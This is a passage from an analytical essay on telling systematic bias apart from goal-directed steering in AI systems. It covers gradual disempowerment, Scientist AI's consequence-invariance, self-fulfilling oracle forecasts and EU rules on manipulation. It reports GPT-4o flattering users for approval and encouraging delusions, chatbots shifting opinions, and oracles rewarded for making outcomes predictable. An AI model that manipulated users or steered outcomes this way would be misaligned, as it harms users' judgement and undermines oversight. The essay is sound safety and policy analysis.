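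Their claim that AI spreads slowly is the weakest part of their case when applied to chatbots. People take time to change their habits, but once they have adopted a product, its maker can change it for all of them at once, as the GPT-4o update showed. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique of the essay, makes a broader objection. It accepts that the effects of AI may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI similar to earlier technologies.

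### How correction fails without an adversary

Markets, regulators and courts can correct an error only after someone has noticed it. A doctor can check a chatbot's answer about a dose against a textbook, but there is no record of the opinions a country would have held without AI. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes the same difficulty in measuring how well economies, cultures and governments serve people, because for many of these systems "we lack external reference points".

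Comparing people who use an AI with people who don't may not help either. In the earlier example of a slanted writing assistant, the average opinion rose from 0.5 to 0.558 when 60% of people used it. People in that model change their minds by reading posts, and everyone reads the same mixture of edited and unedited ones, so users and non-users both end up at 0.558. A researcher comparing the two groups would find no difference and might conclude that the assistant had no effect. To detect the shift, the researcher would need data from before the assistant arrived, or from a separate population that never read posts it had edited.

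People may also like the error. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues, 2026), a review of chatbot design, cites research on conversations that could move users towards false beliefs or towards actions that conflict with their own values. Users rated these conversations more highly than those with an ordinary helpful assistant. This makes markets less likely to correct such errors, because a company that fixed the problem might lose customers to one that didn't.

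Discovery can also come too late. Suppose an error harms 1,000 people a day and takes one day to fix. If someone notices it after four days, it harms 5,000 people. If no one notices it for five years, it harms about 1.8 million. A false alarm that started a war would leave no time for a repair. Fixing the software also doesn't always undo its effects. People whose opinions shifted when they wrote with a biased assistant kept those opinions after researchers told them about the bias.

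An error can therefore persist even when nothing is steering, hiding or adapting it. How much harm such an error does depends on what people measure, what they want and how long the damage lasts, and an AI system's lack of a goal changes none of these.

### Structural and accumulating risks

Some researchers argue that harm could become extremely large in this way, even if no AI system schemes against anyone. Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe gave an early version of this argument in the Lawfare article *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019). They objected to sorting every AI risk into misuse or accidents, because both categories focus on the person or system that directly causes the harm. They added a third category, structural risk, which arises when a technology changes the situation in which people make decisions.

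For example, better image analysis might help one country locate another's mobile nuclear missiles. In a crisis, the second country might then feel pressure to fire them before losing them. The software would have worked correctly, and nobody would have misused it. The Cold War alarms showed that short decision times create real pressure, but the claim that AI will add enough pressure to cause a war is a forecast.

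Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes how many smaller harms could combine into an existential risk, by which she means a risk of human extinction or of a decline from which humanity can't recover. In the usual "decisive" scenarios, a superintelligent AI causes a sudden disaster. In her "accumulative" hypothesis, a series of lesser disruptions weakens society until some further event makes it collapse.

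Her illustration is set in 2040. Manipulation, surveillance and unemployment have already damaged trust and the economy when an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Financial markets crash, riots break out, and governments are too busy with crises at home to cooperate. Regional conflicts then grow into larger wars.

Narayanan and Kapoor object that this story still relies heavily on people such as cyberattackers. They worry about similar social harms but think those harms are unlikely to be existential. They are right that the story relies on people, but the hypothesis requires only a triggering event, which could also be a severe storm that cuts off the power.

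Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that shocks spread, but economies also recovered from it, so it doesn't support the claim that a collapse would be permanent. Kasirzadeh acknowledges that researchers still need to validate the hypothesis, for example with simulations and historical data.

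### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues describe how AI could cause harm without an attacker or a sudden collapse. They argue that economies and governments serve people reasonably well partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers, who then have money to spend, and governments need taxpayers. In the United States, pay for labour has made up around 60% of GDP for over a century.

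If AI does most work better and more cheaply, organisations that keep relying on people will lose out to those that don't. Governments funded mainly by taxes from AI companies will have less reason to listen to citizens. People as a whole could lose the ability to influence their economies, cultures and states even if each AI system does exactly what its owner asked. Kulveit and colleagues think this loss could become permanent and might even lead to human extinction.

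The argument is mostly about AI systems that do people's jobs, so it applies less directly to software that only answers questions. But an official who always follows a predictor's advice has also handed over the decision, even if the predictor gives every answer without regard to its effects.

One objection is that people without wages could live on investments or taxes paid by AI companies. Kulveit and colleagues reply that redistribution would make citizens dependent on a state that no longer depended on them. People might also stay rich while controlling a shrinking part of the economy. The post *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* accepts that humans will stop earning wages, but calls the argument for economic disempowerment "unconvincing as stated". It describes the version without power-seeking AI as interesting and possibly plausible.

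Some steps in the argument have evidence behind them. Wage figures show that the US economy has depended on human work, and the tobacco industry's long campaign shows that companies can use their money to shape both laws and culture. But the wage figures also show a stable share for labour, with no sign yet of the predicted decline. The claims that AI will replace nearly all human work, that institutions will then stop serving people, and that nobody will be able to reverse this still rest on argument rather than evidence.

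In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. for describing societies that slide towards disaster without serious opposition. Their accounts contain feedback that makes the risks worse, he writes, but none that holds them back. He expects people to organise and resist, perhaps long before AI reaches the abilities they fear. He compares this to a bank run, in which customers' fear that a bank will fail can make it fail. Fear of AI could itself cause upheaval, so his criticism doesn't imply a calm future.

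Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice and resist, but they argue that people resist by voting, striking or spending money, and that each of these loses force as AI replaces people. A simple invented model shows how much this disagreement matters. Suppose people lose 12% of their remaining influence each year and win back 10% of all they have lost so far. Their influence then settles at about 45% of its original level. But if the amount they win back also shrinks in proportion to the influence they have left, their influence eventually falls to almost nothing. Nobody has measured either rate or established which version is closer to the truth.

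## Where systematic bias ends and steering begins

Steering and systematic bias are easy to define separately, but they can be hard to tell apart in a working system. For example, if AI made people less useful and they gradually lost influence over their governments and economies as a result, the change might look planned even if nobody had wanted it. Five tests might help distinguish steering from bias: how reliably the system reaches an outcome, whether it recovers from a disturbance, whether anything selected its outputs for their effect, whether its operator knows about the effect, and what the effect is.

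### Reliability

Bengio and colleagues propose testing for intention by checking whether a system reliably produces an outcome that undirected behaviour would almost never reach. They compare such an outcome to a needle in a haystack, which nobody finds reliably without some signal that they are getting closer.

A simple random walk is a counterexample. A marker starts at 0 on a long line and takes a million steps, each to the right with probability 0.51 and to the left with probability 0.49. Its expected final position is

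1,000,000 × (0.51 − 0.49) = 20,000

with a standard deviation of about 1,000, so it ends between 18,000 and 22,000 about 95% of the time. A fair walk, with equal chances of left and right, has the same standard deviation but an expected final position of 0. For a fair walk, 20,000 is 20 standard deviations away, and the chance of getting that far is less than 1 in 10⁸⁸. The leaning walk gets there or close to it nearly every time, but it has no target. It takes the same gamble at every step, wherever it is.

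A constant lean can also be unaimed, so the fair walk is arguably the wrong comparison. But dropping it makes the test much harder to use, because the tester has to know how strongly unaimed systems tend to lean. The nine models that rewrote people's posts leaned quite strongly on some topics.

Reliably reaching an outcome is better evidence of steering when the outcome requires different actions in different situations. Suppose a machine has to open a thousand safes, each with its own ten-digit code. A machine whose bias made it enter 7 for every digit would open almost none of them. To open them all, a machine would have to get information about the codes and use it. Escaping human oversight is more like opening the safes, while a slow drift in public opinion is more like a random walk that leans in one direction.

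The test can also miss steering that mostly fails. If a sales chatbot raises the share of customers who buy from 2% to 3%, it still fails with 97% of them. Among 1,000 customers, it would make about 30 sales instead of 20, and chance alone would produce at least 30 about 2% of the time.

### Response to disturbance

Interfering with both the leaning walk and a system with a target makes them easy to tell apart. Suppose a controller has a target of 20,000 and steps towards it with probability 0.55 from either side. Halfway through the million steps, someone moves the marker 20,000 steps to the left.

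| Type of walk | Ends near, if left alone | Ends near, if moved |
|---|---|---|
| Fair | 0 | −20,000 |
| Leaning right | 20,000 | 0 |
| Controller | 20,000 | 20,000 |

The leaning walk never makes up the lost ground. The controller does so in about 200,000 steps and then stays close to its target.

Bengio and colleagues also use a random walk to explain what consequence-invariance would prevent. In their example, the Predictor's published forecast affects how the marker moves. If it forecasts a 60% chance that the next step goes right, that becomes the actual chance, and the same holds for any forecast between 25% and 75%. A Predictor could therefore push the marker a long way in either direction while remaining accurate.

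Let b(z) be the forecast chance of a step to the right from position z, minus one half. Because the prior treats left and right alike, a consequence-invariant Predictor must satisfy

b(−z) = −b(z)

If it favours right at −10,000, it must favour left by the same amount at 10,000. The controller breaks this rule because it pushes right at both positions. The leaning walk also breaks it because its b is 0.01 everywhere.

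The rule would therefore exclude both a constant lean and steering towards 20,000, but Bengio and colleagues require only the training process to be symmetric. They accept that a Predictor can make asymmetric errors and expect that it almost certainly will before training begins. A trained Predictor could keep a lean that its training never rewarded.

The paper also states two limits of the example. One is that a controller that always pushes the marker back to 0 obeys the rule, because 0 is its own mirror image. In a second version, the marker moves around a ring from a random starting point, and no position is special, so a consequence-invariant Predictor can't drive towards any of them. The other limit is that the protection only applies to an outcome with alternatives that the prior treats as its equals and that the system's language can describe, and it is stronger when there are more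 of them. The paper calls this "a critical caveat that we do not analyze". It probably matters a great deal outside simple examples, because an outcome such as a national power cut has no obvious mirror image.

Recovering from a disturbance doesn't prove that a system is steering, either, since a marble pushed up the side of a bowl also rolls back down. In the earlier example of a slanted writing assistant, the average opinion settled at 0.586. If a news event knocked it down to 0.4 without changing people's initial views, the same process would bring it back to 0.579 within ten rounds. Nobody chose 0.586 as a target. In Tsirtsis and colleagues' model, the average returns there because the assistant keeps pulling every post towards its neutral point.

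A better disturbance is to change which outputs produce the result. If readers grew so tired of cheerful posts in favour of gun control that each one made them like it less, an assistant steering towards support for gun control would change how it wrote, while one with only a systematic bias would keep producing the same posts and reduce support.

Even this can mislead if testers look only at the model. If everyone had suddenly come to hate flattery, GPT-4o would have kept flattering people until OpenAI retrained it, because the model was fixed between updates and only the training process would have responded to the change.

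### Whether anything selected the output for its effect

The test of origin is whether training, or the people in charge of it, favoured certain outputs because of their effects. An auditor can look for evidence of this in training records before a system is released, without waiting for it to act. The rules for training Scientist AI are meant to guarantee that no outputs are favoured for this reason.

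Critics object that the difference between an agent and a non-agent may be only a label. Suppose a developer trains a classifier on old chess games to rate moves from 0 to 100. Nobody rewarded it for winning, so judging by its training, it isn't steering. Someone then connects it to a program that plays the highest-rated move. The combined system wins reliably, and when an opponent blocks one attack, it finds another. The classifier hasn't changed, but people now call its outputs "moves" instead of "ratings".

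The objection is right about the pair but wrong about the classifier. Suppose a father wants his daughter to win, so he always plays the lowest-rated move. The classifier would rate every move as before, because its ratings don't depend on what anyone does with them. If it were steering towards winning, it would start giving the best moves the lowest ratings. Like Karnofsky's tool, the classifier ranks actions but not its own reports.

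Safety, though, may depend on the Predictor and the code around it together. Bengio and colleagues accept that a system built around their Predictor can be an agent even if the Predictor isn't one. They want any agency to be in separate code that people can inspect. An auditor who checked only how developers had trained the Predictor would miss any agency in that code.

Selection can also happen outside a developer's control. A model may learn from advertisements, whose writers chose each phrase because it sold things. Even if the model is trained only to imitate them, with no reward for sales, it learns phrases that were selected for selling. Markets can also select among finished models. Suppose ten companies each release a chatbot with a different accidental lean, and users abandon all but the most flattering. No company trained its chatbot to please people, but the surviving one does,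 and it survived for that reason. A developer who follows Bengio and colleagues' rule against choosing among versions in this way still cannot stop customers from doing it.

The test also has to apply to a specific effect, because the same flattering reply from GPT-4o could be steering toward a user's approval and an undirected influence on the user's delusions.

### Whether a known bias becomes the operator's steering

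Someone can discover an effect that nobody selected and then decide to keep it. For example, after the audit of the "Explain this post" feature, X could delete the guideline that apparently made Grok favour pro-life posts. If X knows about the bias and leaves the guideline in place, the model's answers stay the same, but the bias may now continue because X chose to keep it.

It would help to know what X would do if the bias favoured the other side. If X would keep the guideline either way because it liked livelier answers, the effect on abortion posts would play no part in the decision, and X might be careless but wouldn't be steering opinion on abortion. If X would delete a guideline that favoured pro-choice posts but keep this one, it would be using the guideline to steer. Outsiders can rarely observe both cases, but they can compare how a company responds to different biases in its products.

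The Dutch voting advice is similar. The chatbots kept giving it after the data protection authority's public warning. That made the providers more responsible for the bias, but it isn't evidence that any of them wanted to help Geert Wilders.

Knowledge alone isn't enough for steering. On 6 June 1980, for example, NORAD took a risk by running warning equipment it knew was faulty, but it wasn't steering anyone towards a false alarm.

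A test based on knowledge also favors companies that don't check for bias. A company that never measured its chatbot's political lean could not be said to keep that lean knowingly. To fix this, the test would also have to cover what a company should have known, but it would then be a test of negligence instead of aim.

### Forecasts that make themselves true

A self-fulfilling prediction becomes true because somebody published it. It is a hard case because even an honest forecaster can't avoid affecting the outcome and may know in advance what the effect will be. Suppose a widely trusted AI system publishes the probability that customers will start a run on a certain bank this month. The figures in this example are invented.

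| Published probability | Actual probability after publication |
|---|---|
| 2% | 2% |
| 10% | 5% |
| 30% | 30% |
| 50% | 70% |
| 95% | 95% |

A forecast of 10% would be wrong, because customers would stay fairly calm and the actual probability would be 5%. But 2%, 30% and 95% would all be accurate once published. They are the values of q that satisfy a condition from the Scientist AI paper:

q = Q(run | do(publish q))

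The word "do" marks publication as an action, which can change the future but is not evidence about the past. The Predictor shouldn't conclude that a bank was already in trouble just because someone is about to publish a high figure.

Rewarding the system for its measured accuracy could make matters worse. If it is scored by average squared error, an accurate forecast of q has an expected error of q(1 − q). That is 0.0196 for the forecast of 2% and 0.0475 for 95%, so the system would do better by keeping customers calm. But if a panic made the run 99% likely, a forecast of 99% would have an expected error of 0.0099, and the system would do better by causing the run. Rubi and Johannes warn in *Underspecification of Oracle AI* that judging an oracle on its accuracy gives it an incentive to make the world more predictable.

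They would prefer a "consequence-blind" oracle, which ignores the effects of its prediction when choosing it. They think such an oracle is unlikely to arise by default, and they don't know how to train one. A related idea is to train an oracle to predict what would happen if nobody saw its answer. For the bank, that might produce a single forecast of 3%, which would be slightly too high once published. But this can fail when there are several oracles. In an example from Rubi and Johannes, OpenAI and DeepMind each ask their own oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle ignores the effect of its own forecast but accounts for the other's, so they can still settle on a self-fulfilling price.

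Bengio and colleagues would have the Scaffold, the software around the Predictor, choose which figure to publish. The Predictor estimates what would happen if each possible figure were published. The Scaffold searches for figures that would still be accurate after publication and selects one using explicit criteria that people have audited, such as the lowest predicted probability of a named harm. If there are none, it can publish the figure that comes closest to being accurate. If the named harm were a bank run, it would publish 2%.

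Publishing 2% because it prevents a bank run is steering, by the definition used here. The proposal moves the steering out of the Predictor and into code that people can read and dispute, which is an advantage, but someone still has to write the criteria. Rubi and Johannes point out that choosing the prediction that is better for humanity raises much the same question as aligning an AI that acts directly on the world. Most people would agree about the bank run, but fewer would agree about a self-fulfilling forecast of house prices, because a figure that helps sellers hurts buyers.

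Declining to choose wouldn't make the system neutral. Suppose the software starts with a guess, gets the Predictor's probability of a run if that guess is published, uses that as its next guess, and repeats. It arrives at 2% from any guess below 30%, and at 95% from any guess above 30%. A programmer who entered 50% as the starting guess because it looked impartial would have built software that causes bank runs, though neither she nor the software was steering towards them. If she found out and kept the number, she would be in the same position as X with its guideline.

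### Effects in European law

The customers of a failed bank may not care whether anyone intended the bank run. Similarly, some EU rules apply to an effect whether or not anyone intended it.

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act bans certain kinds of manipulation. According to *Prohibited practices*, guidance from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, the ban applies only when a system meets several conditions at once. The system must use "subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", do so "with the objective or the effect of materially distorting the behaviour of persons", and cause harm or be reasonably likely to. Because of the words "or the effect", the distortion counts even if nobody intended it.

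However, the condition about techniques makes the aim partly relevant again, since a manipulative technique has to be "purposefully" manipulative. It is less clear whether a deceptive technique must be purposeful too. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* lists the techniques with an extra comma, as "purposefully manipulative, or deceptive". On that reading, the ban could cover a system that deceived people by accident.

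The act's preamble separates the intention to distort behaviour from the intention to cause significant harm. The European Commission's *Recital 29* uses almost the same phrase, "with the objective to or the effect of", and adds that a provider doesn't need to intend significant harm, as long as the harm results from manipulative or exploitative practices. But it may not be possible to assume an intention to distort behaviour if the distortion comes from outside factors that the provider couldn't control or reasonably foresee. The recital also covers harms that accumulate over time. Recitals aren't binding on their own, according to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, but courts and authorities use them to interpret the articles.

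The separation matters for the GPT-4o update because OpenAI wanted users' approval but didn't want anyone to become delusional. If a court regarded flattery as a purposefully manipulative technique, OpenAI could not defend itself by showing that it didn't wish to harm people. The ban seems less likely to cover the Dutch voting advice, because nobody has shown that the chatbots used a manipulative technique or that the advice caused significant harm.

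Article 34 of the Digital Services Act (European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2022/2065*, 2022) is broader, with no condition about techniques or objectives. It requires the largest platforms to assess the risks that arise from the design, functioning or use of their services. They must do this at least once a year, and before they launch features likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The risks listed in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment* include "any actual or foreseeable negative effects on civic discourse and electoral processes" and serious harm to people's physical and mental well-being.

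The word "foreseeable" means that a platform has to consider effects it could have predicted, even if it avoided looking for them. In practice, regulators have been more cautious. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026) criticises the first report by the European board that oversees this part of the act for considering only risks that had already materialised. A slow shift in opinion might never appear in such a report, because it is hard to show that it has happened.

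The EU also has a code of practice that AI companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. Bengio chaired one of the working groups behind its safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, 2025). The chapter is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models, according to the European Commission's *GPAI code of practice*. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) describes four risks that get particular attention in the code, including "harmful manipulation". Manipulation ordinarily implies an aim, so the term doesn't fit an accidental lean well. But companies that sign must also look for broader risks, including risks to public health, fundamental rights and democratic processes, and an accidental lean can harm any of these.

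### The five tests applied

The table has a separate row for each of the GPT-4o update's two effects.

| Effect | Reliable? | Recovers after a disturbance? | Selected for? | Known and kept? | Harm shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing assistants shift opinion | The lean in the texts is | Yes in the network model, with no chosen target | No sign of it | Known, but with no general fix | Not for ordinary assistants |
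| Dutch chatbots favour two parties | Yes | Untested | Probably not | Mostly, after October 2025 | Wrong advice in tests |
| GPT-4o wins users' approval | Yes | Probably, through retraining | Yes | In part, until August 2025 | Yes, in experiments on flattery |
| GPT-4o encourages delusions | No, only in some users | No sign of it | No | Disputed | Yes, in individual cases |
| Computers report false missile attacks | No | No | No | Only on 6 June 1980 | Bomber crews on alert |
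| Models share mistakes | Yes | No sign of it | No sign of it | Known, but with no full fix | Wrong answers graded as right |

Only GPT-4o's pursuit of approval looks like steering by all three tests of reliability, disturbance and origin. If reliability were the only test, the voting advice and the shared mistakes would also count as steering, and if harm were the only test, the delusions would count. No single test gives a sensible answer in every row, partly because people want to know about steering for different reasons.

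One reason to distinguish bias from steering is to predict what a system will do after someone repairs it. Disturbance and origin are the most useful tests for that. If the pharmacy's chatbot were corrected but still trained on sales, it would probably develop a new profitable error. Replacing NORAD's faulty chip carried no similar risk, because nothing was pushing the system to send a 2 in some other way. The size of the effect is a poor guide to what happens after a repair, since the chip could have contributed to a nuclear war and was still easy to repair.

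Another reason to distinguish bias from steering is to decide who is to blame. Blame depends mostly on whether the operator knew about the bias, what a fix would have cost, and whether the operator would have tolerated the opposite bias. These are facts about people, so two companies with identical models could deserve very different amounts of blame.

A regulator deciding whether to require safeguards mainly needs to know how much harm is foreseeable and how many people it could reach. Requiring proof that outputs were aimed at a result would exempt the Dutch chatbots and encourage companies not to investigate why their models are biased. But an effect alone can't justify a restriction, because accurate and useful outputs also have effects. A forecaster shouldn't have to withhold a correct storm warning because it would reduce an ice-cream seller's sales. The regulator also has to weigh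 what people would lose without the output, which is easy for a storm forecast and much harder for a writing assistant that millions of people like.
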